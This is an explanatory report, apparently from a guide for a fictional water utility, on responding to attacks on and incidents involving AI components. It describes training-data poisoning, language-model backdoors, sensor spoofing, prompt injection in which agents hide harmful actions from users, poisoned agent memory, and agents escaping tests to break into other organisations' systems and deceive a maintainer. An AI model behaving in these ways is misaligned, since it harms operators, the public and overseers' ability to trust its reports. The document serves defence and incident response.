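A plan to revert to manual operation depends on people being able to run the process that way, and a SANS survey cited by the OT Cyber Coalition suggests that many organisations don't know whether they can. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control systems. Of those, 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially and 40% did not know.

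The large "don't know" group is more worrying than the 15%, because it implies that nobody has tried. Executives in a separate, smaller SANS survey were much more confident. All who answered expected production to continue through a complete compromise of office IT, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The two groups answered different questions, so their answers don't directly contradict each other. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, adds that the survey was sponsored by seven vendors, several of which sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. The answers are also self-assessments, and people who have never run a plant by hand for two days could overestimate or underestimate their ability to do it.

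In an earlier SANS survey, from 2023, 56% of respondents said they had a documented, exercised plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident. That was an easier standard to meet, since a plant can have such a plan and still not have enough operators for a second day.

Even 48 hours may be too short. Hinton reports that 31% of the ransomware incidents in the 2026 survey caused 8 to 30 days of downtime, and another 11% caused one to three months.

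A manual fallback needs equipment that people can work by hand and enough trained people close by. The attack on Ukraine's electricity grid on 23 December 2015 involved no AI, but it illustrates both needs. Intruders took over control systems at three regional distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The intruders had also damaged the devices that linked substations to the control centres, so the companies had to operate parts of the network manually long after power returned. Some manual work is harder than closing a breaker, such as choosing a chlorine dose every hour as the river changes.

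The fictional utility can measure its capacity for manual operation by timing the tasks involved. Suppose that each hour requires 15 minutes for a hand sample, 20 for readings around the works, 5 to adjust the pumps and 5 to write the log. That is 45 minutes of work per hour, so a lone operator would fall behind at the first alarm, and the utility needs two people per shift. With 12-hour shifts, four qualified people could cover 48 hours by alternating. Filling two posts all week takes 336 hours of work, or 8.4 people at 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A utility with five qualified operators can therefore run manually for a weekend but not a month, and its plan should state that limit.

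A team with enough people may still depend on a few of them. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response or create severe operational risk. At the utility, the veterans may be the only employees who have ever dosed chlorine without the recommender.

### Skill loss

CISA and its partners warn that relying heavily on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails, but they offer no measurements. Better evidence comes from other occupations. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or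 recognising a failed instrument.

In medicine, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

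Neither study measured how quickly water operators lose their manual skills, but the pilots' results suggest that operators should practise deciding when to adjust the dosing pump. They may forget this even if they can still work the pump, and a drill that tests only the switch to manual control would miss the problem.

The utility could have each operator write down a dose before seeing the recommender's proposal, perhaps on one shift a month, and record the difference between the two. A growing gap would mean either that the operator is losing the skill or that the model is drifting, and a hand sample after each dose would help tell which. Operators should also run a full shift on conventional control several times a year, including in winter and after heavy rain, when choosing the dose is hardest.

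## Investigating an attack on a model and returning it to service

Once the process is running safely without the AI component, the utility has time to find out whether somebody tampered with the component. Investigators should save the evidence first, because restarting, updating or retraining the component can destroy what they need to tell an attack from a malfunction.

### What to save before a restart

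The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, including a copy of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). But a plant can't leave a suspect model controlling a dose during the copying, so the utility should first bypass the recommender, then make the copies, and only then shut the model down.

The table lists the evidence roughly in the order in which it disappears.

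| Evidence | How soon it can disappear | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine in the water | Minutes to hours, because it decays | Utility |
| The agent's open session | As soon as someone closes or restarts it | Mostly the vendor |
| Network traffic | Days, if a recorder is running; otherwise at once | Utility |
| Prompts, retrieved documents, outputs and tool calls | Days or weeks, when the vendor's retention period ends | Mostly the vendor |
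| Agent memory and its index of reference documents | At the agent's next update to them | Utility or vendor |
| Weights, settings and hashes | At the next update or reinstallation | Utility for the recommender, vendors for the rest |
| Snapshot of the training data | At the next retraining | Vendor; the utility has the original readings |
| Sensor history | Months or years, when the historian averages old readings | Utility |

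The utility can't copy the models behind the pump-failure predictor and the work-order agent, because both run on vendors' servers. Within the first hour, IT security should ask each vendor in writing to stop deleting records for the affected accounts and dates. Some evidence will still be unavailable. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that leading AI companies typically don't show users a model's raw reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. Without it, investigators have to work from the model's outputs and its tool calls (its requests to other software).

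Whoever makes a copy should record its hash, the time, and how far off each system's clock is. If the historian's clock is four minutes slow, a dose change can appear to come before the login that caused it.

### Why a replay may not reproduce the fault

Replaying the recorded inputs through the saved copy of the dosing recommender is a good test because the model's output is normally repeatable. If the copy reproduces the logged doses, the fault lies in the inputs or in what the model learned. If it doesn't, the logged doses were produced under different conditions, such as a different version of the model, other settings, or inputs that somebody altered after the historian recorded them.

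A real attack on a language model may fail when investigators rerun it. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded once. Many failed the second time on the same model, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. An attack that works half the time will fail five times in a row only 3% of the time, so five failed reruns are fairly good evidence against an attack that works that often. If the attack works 5% of the time, ten reruns will all fail in 60% of cases, and investigators would need 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

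The vendor may also have updated the model since the incident, or the agent may have rewritten its memory. In *AI-IRS*, a presentation from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Nimura (2026) argues that evaluators should recreate what happened, not just repeat pre-deployment tests. For the work-order agent, this means loading the saved memory, documents and tool responses into an isolated copy that can't create real orders.

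### Poisoned training data

An intruder who poisons the historian, or the files that a vendor exports from it, may need to change very little. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* reports a test of 11 attack detectors on data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small research plant. The experimenters mixed recordings of attacks into the data from which the detectors learned what normal operation looks like. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of attacks it finds with the share of its alarms that are real. A perfect detector scores 1.

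When 1% of attack recordings was added to the training data, the scores of four of the five best detectors fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.44. Four simpler detectors, which had scored 0.73–0.81 on clean data, lost at most 0.07, even at 10%. Random noise in the training data made little difference to any of them. The tests covered detectors, not dosing models, and used data from one plant, so the numbers won't carry over directly. But 1% of a year of half-hourly records is less than four days, so a utility could contaminate its own training data this much by leaving one old incident in the archive as "normal".

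Souly, Rando and colleagues studied language-model backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, hiding in the training text 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents failed to create the backdoor, but 250 succeeded at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

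The utility can't check the training text of the agent's language model, and ordinary tests wouldn't reveal a backdoor, since the model behaves normally without the trigger. However, Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned documents. A more immediate risk for a utility is that a vendor fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on the utility's own work orders. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

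A playbook for the dosing recommender could run as follows:

1. Bypass the model, stop all retraining, and list every other model that learned from the same records.
2. Compare the training snapshot with records the intruder probably couldn't reach, such as an offline backup or the paper log of hand samples.
3. Train two test copies, one with the suspect records and one without. If only the first proposes the wrong doses, the records are the likely cause.
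4. Find and close the access that let somebody change them.
5. Correct the records in the historian and in every exported file. Discard every model trained on them and retrain from verified data.

Checking the records against physical quantities helps with the second step. At a dose of 1.2 mg/L and a flow of 30,000 cubic metres of water a day, the works should use 36 kg of chlorine a day. If deliveries and tank levels account for only 30 kg, either a meter was wrong or somebody changed the records. *BALLAST* (2026), which proposes a defence for industrial control systems, reports that an independent physics check alongside a learned model cut the success rate of poisoning attacks from 78.5% to 12.1%.

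The Coalition for Secure AI's playbook for this attack covers only detection. A script scans the data for unusual distributions and labels, then a person reviews the scores. An operator has to add steps for containment and recovery. The operator also has to include a process engineer in the review, because a data scientist may not know that snowmelt caused a week of unusual data in April.

People often forget to check the test data for poisoning. In the SWaT experiment, the data for setting alarm thresholds and for the final test were clean by design. At a real plant, both may come from the same historian as the training data, and a poisoned model can then pass its acceptance test because the test contains the same false readings. Retraining from a clean starting point is safer than training the existing model further on good data. Souly and colleagues found that further training weakened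 a backdoor slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had inserted it.

### Manipulated sensor inputs

In this attack, somebody changes the readings before they reach the model. The model itself is intact and its hash matches. Researchers have studied such attacks since at least 2015, when they carried out 36 attacks on the SWaT plant. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes SWaT as a working six-stage purification plant that treats about five gallons a minute. In one attack, according to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), the attackers falsified a tank's level readings and switched off a pump to make the tank overflow.

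Newer attacks are harder to detect. In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2026), a generative model produced false power-grid readings that were consistent with the grid's physics. Machine-learning detectors missed these attacks 84% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the next-best attack. A conventional statistical check for bad grid data missed 83%. The detectors missed 82% of the attacks when 10% of sensors were compromised and 78% when all of them were, so controlling more sensors did not help the attacker evade detection.

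This is less discouraging than it looks, because the detectors were judging readings that the attacker had partly written. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) argues that an intruder is far more likely to control a few sensors than to alter every reading in a plant in perfect coordination. Some readings should therefore still be true, and investigators can find them by checking instruments one at a time.

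The Coalition for Secure AI lists tampering with inputs as a type of incident, but none of its six sample playbooks deals with sensors, so an OT operator has to write this one:

1. Bypass the model and take a hand sample.
2. Read the same quantity at every point on its path: the instrument's own display, the PLC, the historian and the model's input log. Suppose the first three show 0.4 mg/L of chlorine and the input log shows 0.7. Somebody or something changed the value between the historian and the model.
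3. Isolate the device or connection where the value changes. If the PLC's own value is false, conventional control is unsafe too, and staff have to run the dosing by hand.
4. Reload the affected device from a verified copy and change its passwords.
5. Mark the false readings in the historian so that nobody trains a model on them.

Recorded network traffic can settle the second step when the stored readings don't. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) includes SWaT test cases in which the historian doesn't show the abnormal value. A utility that records traffic between the PLC and the historian can check what the PLC sent.

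*Baiting AI* (2026) found on an industrial testbed that slow attacks were harder to detect than abrupt ones, and that they wore out equipment and slightly reduced quality. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulated an intruder who changes the fluoride dose and falsifies the sensor signal to hide it. PASAD, a detection method, caught this more reliably than CUSUM, a control chart that adds up small errors and resembles the running average described earlier. A utility that relies on such a chart should not treat a month without alarms as proof that nobody altered the readings. A hand sample would expose the false signal once the difference between the sample and the sensor reading exceeded the sample's margin of error.

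Maintenance staff can also make the damage worse. If two analysers disagree and a technician recalibrates the accurate one to match the falsified one, the plant loses its best evidence and has a second wrong instrument. The plan should forbid recalibration until investigators have recorded both readings.

### Prompt injection of an operator assistant

The work-order agent reads contractors' notes, and a note can contain instructions addressed to the agent. NIST also calls this "agent hijacking". The attacker needs only a way to put text where the agent will read it, and doesn't need access to the utility's network.

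Dziemian and colleagues tested how often such attacks work in a three-week public competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user in its final answer. Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, and success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants knew which action they had to cause and saw the conversation in advance, so a real attacker would usually do worse. The hiding matters more to investigators than the success rates, because it makes the agent's own account of what it did poor evidence. Investigators should read the log of tool calls instead.

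Models from mid-2026 resist attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0% of cases when 15 attempts were allowed, and that none worked in 129 browser scenarios. Resistance still depends on where the text comes from. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed into a chat but 3.77% of those hidden in outside content. A vendor's assistant may also run on a cheaper model. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested many small and older models, judged 19.6% of attacked runs compromised on average.

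Test results also depend on the kind of injection used. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared injections aimed at one fixed outcome with injections that push the agent towards a wrong answer close to the right one. On one benchmark, switching from the first kind to the second raised GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on the first attempt from 0.8% to 13.7%, and Claude Opus 5's from 0.7% to 3.4%. With three attempts, the second kind succeeded in 32.4% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.5% against Claude Opus 5. At a plant, an order to open every valve would alarm any supervisor, but an order to service pump 14 instead of pump 41 would probably go unnoticed.

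A playbook for the work-order agent could be:

1. Recall technicians who are working on the agent's recent orders, starting with those at safety and dosing equipment.
2. Suspend the agent's account and keep the suspect document unchanged.
3. Run an isolated copy of the agent many times with the document and many times without it, and compare the tool calls.
4. Remove the document from every place the agent can read, including email threads that quote it.
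5. Check each order drafted since the document arrived, and inspect the equipment where a technician has already done the work.
6. Replace any password or access key the agent could have exposed.

In the Coalition for Secure AI's playbook, the response depends on how the injection arrived: quarantine the session if it came through user input, filter or remove the document if it came through retrieved content, and take the agent offline if its own instructions were altered. The next steps are to alert the security team and log the event. Sorting injections this way is useful, but the playbook has no step for telling the control room or finding actions the agent has already taken. In a plant, that search takes most of the effort. If the agent drafts 20 orders a day and the malicious note arrived nine days ago, the supervisor has 180 orders to check. The playbook also includes a search for known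 attack wording, which won't catch a note that reads like ordinary maintenance advice.

Investigators may use an AI tool to summarise the logs. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that such tools can also become targets. The logs contain the text that misled the first agent, and that text could mislead the tool too. The tool should run in isolation, and a person should read the original note.

Giving an assistant read-only access limits the damage an attack can do. *PVDetector* (2026) gives the example of a factory assistant that can read SCADA data but not change anything, and that must add "Requires engineer verification" to its diagnoses. A wrong diagnosis from such an assistant can still send a technician to the wrong machine.

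### Poisoned reference documents and agent memory

An injected note normally affects only the task in which the agent reads it. But if the false text gets into the agent's saved memory, or into the manuals and procedures the agent looks up, it can affect every later task.

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, by planting harmful instructions in their memory files, with ten trials for each combination of model and attack. Claude Opus 4.7 followed an instruction to install software with known security flaws in nine of ten trials, and GPT-5.5 did so in eight. Neither model followed an instruction to expose a private key. But in trials that ran over several sessions, Opus 4.7 left the instruction to expose the key in the file every time, where a weaker model might later follow it. GPT-5.2 didn't install the flawed software, but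 in one case it moved the instruction into the file that loads at the start of every session.

Claude Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to code from the first session, which already contained the harmful lines and made them look normal. An agent's past work can therefore keep an attack going after someone has deleted the instruction. They also found it hard to make an agent overwrite its memory by showing it outside text, so a poisoned memory file may mean that someone had ordinary access to the disk or that staff copied a configuration from the internet.

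For this attack, the utility could take these steps:

1. Suspend the agent and make a read-only copy of its memory, its document index and the source documents.
2. Compare each document with the approved version, and find out who changed it and when. Test the suspect entry on an isolated copy of the agent.
3. Rebuild the memory and index from approved documents. Deleting only the bad entry leaves any copy the agent has made elsewhere.
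4. Search old work orders, templates and summaries for the same instruction in other words.
5. Check the work that followed from it.

The Coalition for Secure AI offers the most useful guidance on this stage. Three of its sample playbooks cover poisoned memory or documents. After detection, all three call for isolating the bad records, having a person review them, and cleaning or rebuilding the store. Its general advice for a model with memory includes resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. Responders should make copies of both first.

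A plant needs a different reviewer, however. Suppose somebody changes the calibration interval for the chlorine analyser from 30 days to 90 in the electronic procedure. The file contains no hidden instruction or odd wording, and the agent follows the procedure exactly. Only an engineer with the signed original is likely to notice the change. Technicians may also have printed the altered version, so somebody has to collect the paper copies.

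### Choosing a known good state

The utility should restore a version of the model from before the intruder gained access, which may be long before anyone noticed a problem. If the intruder got in during March and the bad doses began in June, a backup from May may already contain the false data. When investigators can't date the break-in, they should choose an older version and check its training data against independent records.

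For the recommender, a known good state includes the weights, the training data, the settings, the software that prepares the inputs, and a set of recorded inputs with the doses the model should propose for them. An engineer can restore all of these. For the agent, the utility can restore its own instructions and documents, but the vendor may have retired the language model the agent used. If the old instructions run on a new model, the utility needs to test the combination as if it had just bought it.

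CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025) adds that a team should work out which decisions the compromised model influenced. Restoring the model doesn't undo these decisions, which at the utility include chemical orders based on false forecasts and any changes engineers made to PLC limits to suit the model.

### Restarting in steps

The recommender could return in four stages. The durations are examples.

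| Stage | What happens | Minimum length | Return to the previous stage if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The model runs offline on recorded inputs from all seasons and from the incident | One year of records | A dose is one the process engineer would reject |
| Shadow running | The model runs beside the live process, but operators don't see its proposals | 14 days | Its forecast errors cross a control limit |
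| Restricted use | Day-shift operators see proposals; the PLC accepts only small changes | 7 days | A hand sample disagrees with the forecast |
| Normal use | All shifts use it, with extra hand samples | 30 days | Any unexplained proposal |

During shadow running, operators don't apply the model's proposed doses, so the utility can't measure what those doses would have done to the water. It can partly make up for this with its control chart of forecast errors, as long as the model makes each forecast for the dose the operator actually used. A process engineer has to judge the proposed doses. Operators shouldn't see them at this stage, because they might start to follow them.

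CoSAI recommends checking a model's behaviour over time after recovery, because a team can't verify that a model is clean the way it can after removing malware. Returning the model to service in stages lets the team make these checks while limiting the harm from a wrong dose.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the restored model makes *n* proposals and none is wrong. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this rate is about 3/*n*.

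With 300 failure-free trials, the limit is about 3/300, or 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure only 4.9% of the time. With 3,000 trials the limit is 0.1%. At 48 proposals a day, the limits look like this:

| Failure-free trials | Time needed | Failure rate below about | Wrong proposals still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 hours | 26% | 12 a day |
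| 300 | 6 days | 1% | One every 2 days |
| 3,000 | 9 weeks | 0.1% | One every 3 weeks |

A model that passes 300 trials could still propose a wrong dose every other day. The 14 days of shadow running in the example provide 672 trials and support a limit of about 0.45%. The first row also applies to Gadgil and colleagues' results, where "never" means none in ten trials. One wrong proposal in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and the utility shouldn't dismiss the failure and continue the count.

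The formula assumes that trials are independent and resemble future use. Forty-eight proposals on a calm day amount to little more than one independent trial, because the water hardly changes. The replay stage should therefore include storms, snowmelt and the switch between water sources, which may not occur during two weeks of live running.

### Why a clean test doesn't rule out an attack

The calculation doesn't apply to an attack, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose a backdoor responds to one possible input in a million. A test with 3,000 random inputs has a 99.7% chance of missing it, in which case the utility would report a failure rate below 0.1%. The attacker knows the trigger and uses it every time, so the failure rate during an attack is 100%.

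Failed attacks are only slightly better evidence. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, commented on a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts had failed. The formula would put the success rate below 0.05%. But that figure applies to attackers like those who took part, and Willison points out that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. Attackers can also keep trying. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

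A result from one setting may not hold in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers had broken through in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A utility that tests its agent in a chat window therefore learns little about how the agent handles contractors' notes.

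The utility should still have skilled people attack the restored system, using the saved attack, variations on it and current techniques. Old attacks go out of date quickly, so the organisers of the competition have kept repeating it with new scenarios, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). These tests can find weaknesses for the utility to fix, but they can't put an upper limit on the risk, even if every attack fails.

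The decision to restart should therefore depend on what an attacker could achieve if the model failed again. The recommender can go back into service if the PLC still enforces fixed dose limits, a separate instrument checks the water, and investigators have closed the intruder's way in. The agent can go back to drafting orders if a supervisor reads each one before release. If the vendor proposes to let the agent release routine orders by itself, the utility should refuse, however well it did in the tests.

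## Incidents that involve AI agents: the operator's own, a third party's and an attacker's

An AI agent takes actions on its own, so the response to an agent incident starts with stopping the agent. How a utility does this depends on whose agent it is. A utility can suspend its own agent's account within a minute. If another company's agent breaks in during a test, the utility can block its connections, but only that company can switch it off. An attacker won't agree to switch off an agent, so the utility has to block the agent's access and prevent it from getting back in.

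### The operator's own agent

NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an adversary directed. The actions must also compromise a policy, control or security measure that limits an agent's task or keeps it under human oversight. The limit can be implicit, and the actions don't have to affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) points out that near-misses are worth recording because they can reveal gaps in the controls.

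This is a much lower bar than "loss of control", which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines as a potentially catastrophic failure of human oversight over a general-purpose AI. A utility could have several SI control incidents a year without any danger to its water.

The fictional utility's work-order agent may draft orders but not release them. The table shows how the definitions would apply to it.

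| What the agent does | Why | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts an order for pump 41 instead of pump 14 | It misreads a fault report | AI malfunction |
| Releases an order without the supervisor | Nobody told it to, but its account had the permission by mistake | SI control incident |
| Tries to release an order, and the software refuses | Nobody told it to, and its account lacks the permission | Near-miss |
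| Releases an order without the supervisor | A contractor's note contains hidden instructions | Attack on an AI system |

An agent that follows a contractor's hidden instructions falls outside the definition because an adversary directed it. The agencies also exclude a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. This makes sense because these incidents need different repairs from actions that nobody instructed. After an injection, the utility has to find the malicious note and whoever planted it. An agent that acted uninstructed may well do the same thing again unless somebody changes its permissions or instructions.

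In a press release about the practices, NSA (2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "outside of the user's intent". That description would fit an agent hijacked by prompt injection, so an operator should copy the formal definition into its plan.

A supervisor who finds an unauthorised order won't know at first whether anyone directed it. The prompt-injection playbook is safe to start with in either case, because its first steps are to recall technicians, suspend the agent and keep the evidence. IT security should also close the agent's sessions and cancel its access keys, because suspending an account may not end a session that is already running.

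Stopping an agent that controls equipment is harder. Suppose the utility later buys an agent that rotates duty between two pumps, and somebody suspends its account after it has started pump 14 but before it has stopped pump 41. Both pumps are left running and the pressure rises. To avoid this, the operator should first switch the pumps to local control, which makes them ignore the agent, and then set them by hand. After that, IT security can suspend the account.

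### Which of the ten key practices carry over

The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but NSA strongly encourages all organisations that use SI to adopt them, according to its press release. The table lists them, with a suggestion for how the utility could apply each one to its work-order agent.

| Stage | Key practice | At the fictional utility |
|---|---|---|
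| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | The agent's account can create drafts and do nothing else |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | The plan names who may suspend the agent |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | An alarm sounds if the agent tries to release an order |
| Detect | 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Logs go to a server the agent can't reach; staff set off the alarm on purpose once a month |
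| Respond | 5. Evidence | IT security saves the session, tool calls and memory |
| Respond | 6. Shutting down undesired activity | IT security suspends the account and cancels its keys |
| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before a restart | Somebody removes the permission the agent misused and tests the change |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | The supervisor tells the vendor and any contractor whose work changed |
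| Report | 9. Notifying government | The utility follows the reporting rules for its sector |
| Report | 10. Sharing information publicly | The utility warns others that use the same product |

The advice on technical controls carries over best. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires and, where possible, limiting its network connections to an approved list. The list for the work-order agent would be short, because it needs very little beyond the maintenance system and its vendor's cloud. The agencies also advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so the utility should assume that the agent will eventually use any permission it has by mistake. Clear instructions about the limits of the task, which the agencies also recommend, are worth writing, but they don't physically prevent the agent from exceeding those limits.

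They also recommend a policy that sets out responses to particular scenarios and is enforced automatically. A simple example is a daily limit on the number of orders the agent can draft. The agent normally drafts about 20 a day, so the utility could suspend it automatically at 40. If a fault made the agent draft an order every ten seconds, it would reach the limit in under seven minutes. Without a limit, a supervisor who checked the queue after an eight-hour night would find 2,880 orders.

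Some of the agencies' advice is for a different kind of organisation. They want developers to watch for channels through which an agent could copy its model's weights, but the utility doesn't have the weights. They suggest single-use computing infrastructure, which suits a temporary test but not an agent deployed permanently. They also allow AI systems to attack an organisation's controls as a test, provided that actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems, which rules out testing on a utility's live plant.

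Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies want executives more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. A utility can follow this for restarts, but it would be a mistake for pauses, for the same reason that a night operator shouldn't have to wake a manager before bypassing the dosing recommender.

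Johnson also reports a warning against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that AI developers rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is so much data to check. At the utility, a person can read the orders because there are only 20 a day.

Guidance for organizations adopting agents may be a better starting point for a utility. One example is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the NSA, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and others released in April (NSA, 2026).

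### A third party's agent

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Johnson reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models that summer, and that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred.

A utility could become the victim of an AI agent even if nobody has a reason to attack it. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours using public data to trace what OpenAI agents had done between March and September. They found that the agents had gained access to staging environments, which are servers for testing software before release, and had probed websites, including those of the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. The agents had apparently been researching public health statistics and other data. Water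 utilities publish statistics too, and an agent that can't find the table it needs on a utility's website may look for a way into the utility's systems.

The victim should treat this as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. NIST, NSA and CISA classify a control incident by the AI that caused it and a cybersecurity incident by what was threatened, so one break-in can be a control incident for the agent's developer and a cybersecurity incident for the utility. The agent enters "without lawful authority", so the utility's plan applies even if it takes its definition of an incident directly from SP 800-61. The lack of malice shouldn't slow the response, because an agent that changes a chlorine setting while looking for a data file does as much harm as a saboteur who makes the same change.

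#### What the victim needs

The main difference from a criminal intrusion is that the agent's developer can help, if the utility can reach the right person. Customer support probably won't be able to stop a test at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The plan should list the security contacts of the largest AI developers and of the utility's own AI vendors, with a second way to reach each one.

The developer may also be the first to call, so the utility needs a published security contact that reaches somebody at weekends. An attacker could pose as a helpful AI company, so whoever answers should call back on a number from the plan before sharing anything. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes a similar deception in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into approving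 malicious code.

The utility could put these requests to the developer:

- Confirmation that the agents have stopped, and how the developer knows.
- The start and end times, network addresses and accounts involved.
- Every command and tool call that touched the utility's systems.
- A list of the data, passwords and keys the agents saw or copied, and where the copies are now.
- Anything the agents left behind, such as new accounts, files or scheduled tasks.
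- A promise to preserve all of these records and to report later findings.

The last request matters because first accounts can be incomplete. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that both companies later admitted their incidents went further than they had first said. A utility that deletes its own logs after a reassuring first call may be unable to check a revised account. Majid and colleagues, working from public information, couldn't rule out access to sensitive data, partly because some records had disappeared or were inaccessible.

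Identifying agent traffic is harder. Network addresses supplied by the developer help, but an agent may connect through another company's service, and its traffic may not be labeled. SANS recommends decoys such as fake passwords, because an automated intruder tries things quickly and indiscriminately. The utility could create an office account called "scada-backup" that no employee uses. Any login to it would be suspicious, so an alarm on that account would avoid most of the false positives that make other alarms hard to trust. The alarm wouldn't show whether the intruder is an agent, or whose agent it is, but it would give IT security a time and a network address to send to a developer.

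SANS bases its advice on a debrief by the victim of a July 2026 agent incident that it doesn't name. The victim's detection tools worked, but the alerts had the wrong severity and came on a weekend, so nobody on call received a page. The responders then had to reconstruct about 20,000 commands. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take one person 167 hours, or about four working weeks.

An AI tool could sort the commands, but SANS warns that a commercial model's safety controls may prevent it from processing evidence of an attack. SANS advises arranging an alternative in advance and says small teams can rent computing capacity instead of buying hardware. A small utility might do better to contract with an incident response firm and ask whether the firm has arranged such an alternative.

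#### Do the key practices neglect victims?

The practices in NIST's playbook do mention victims, though Parnes criticizes the playbook for leaving them exposed. Practice 2.3 calls for channels through which affected third parties can report an incident or send information, and practice 8 calls for coordination with affected parties. If every developer followed both, an affected utility could contact the developer and expect a response.

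The criticism is still largely right. The practices are voluntary and written for the organisation whose agent escaped. A reporting channel helps only if the victim knows whose agent it was. The practices also give a victim no right to the developer's logs, so a utility with no contract with the developer has to rely on the developer's goodwill or on the courts. NIST plans further work on coordination among "model developers, deployers, and users", but a utility is none of these when somebody else's test agent enters its network. Until that changes, a utility should assume it will have to investigate with its own records.

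### An attacker's agent

CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) covers software that uses language models and AI agents to automate stages of an attack, and names five such frameworks, including ARTEX and HexStrike. By then, CISA had observed and responded to numerous incidents in the United States, at federal civilian agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure organisations. The alert doesn't give the number of incidents, break down the infrastructure cases by sector, or report whether any intruder reached OT.

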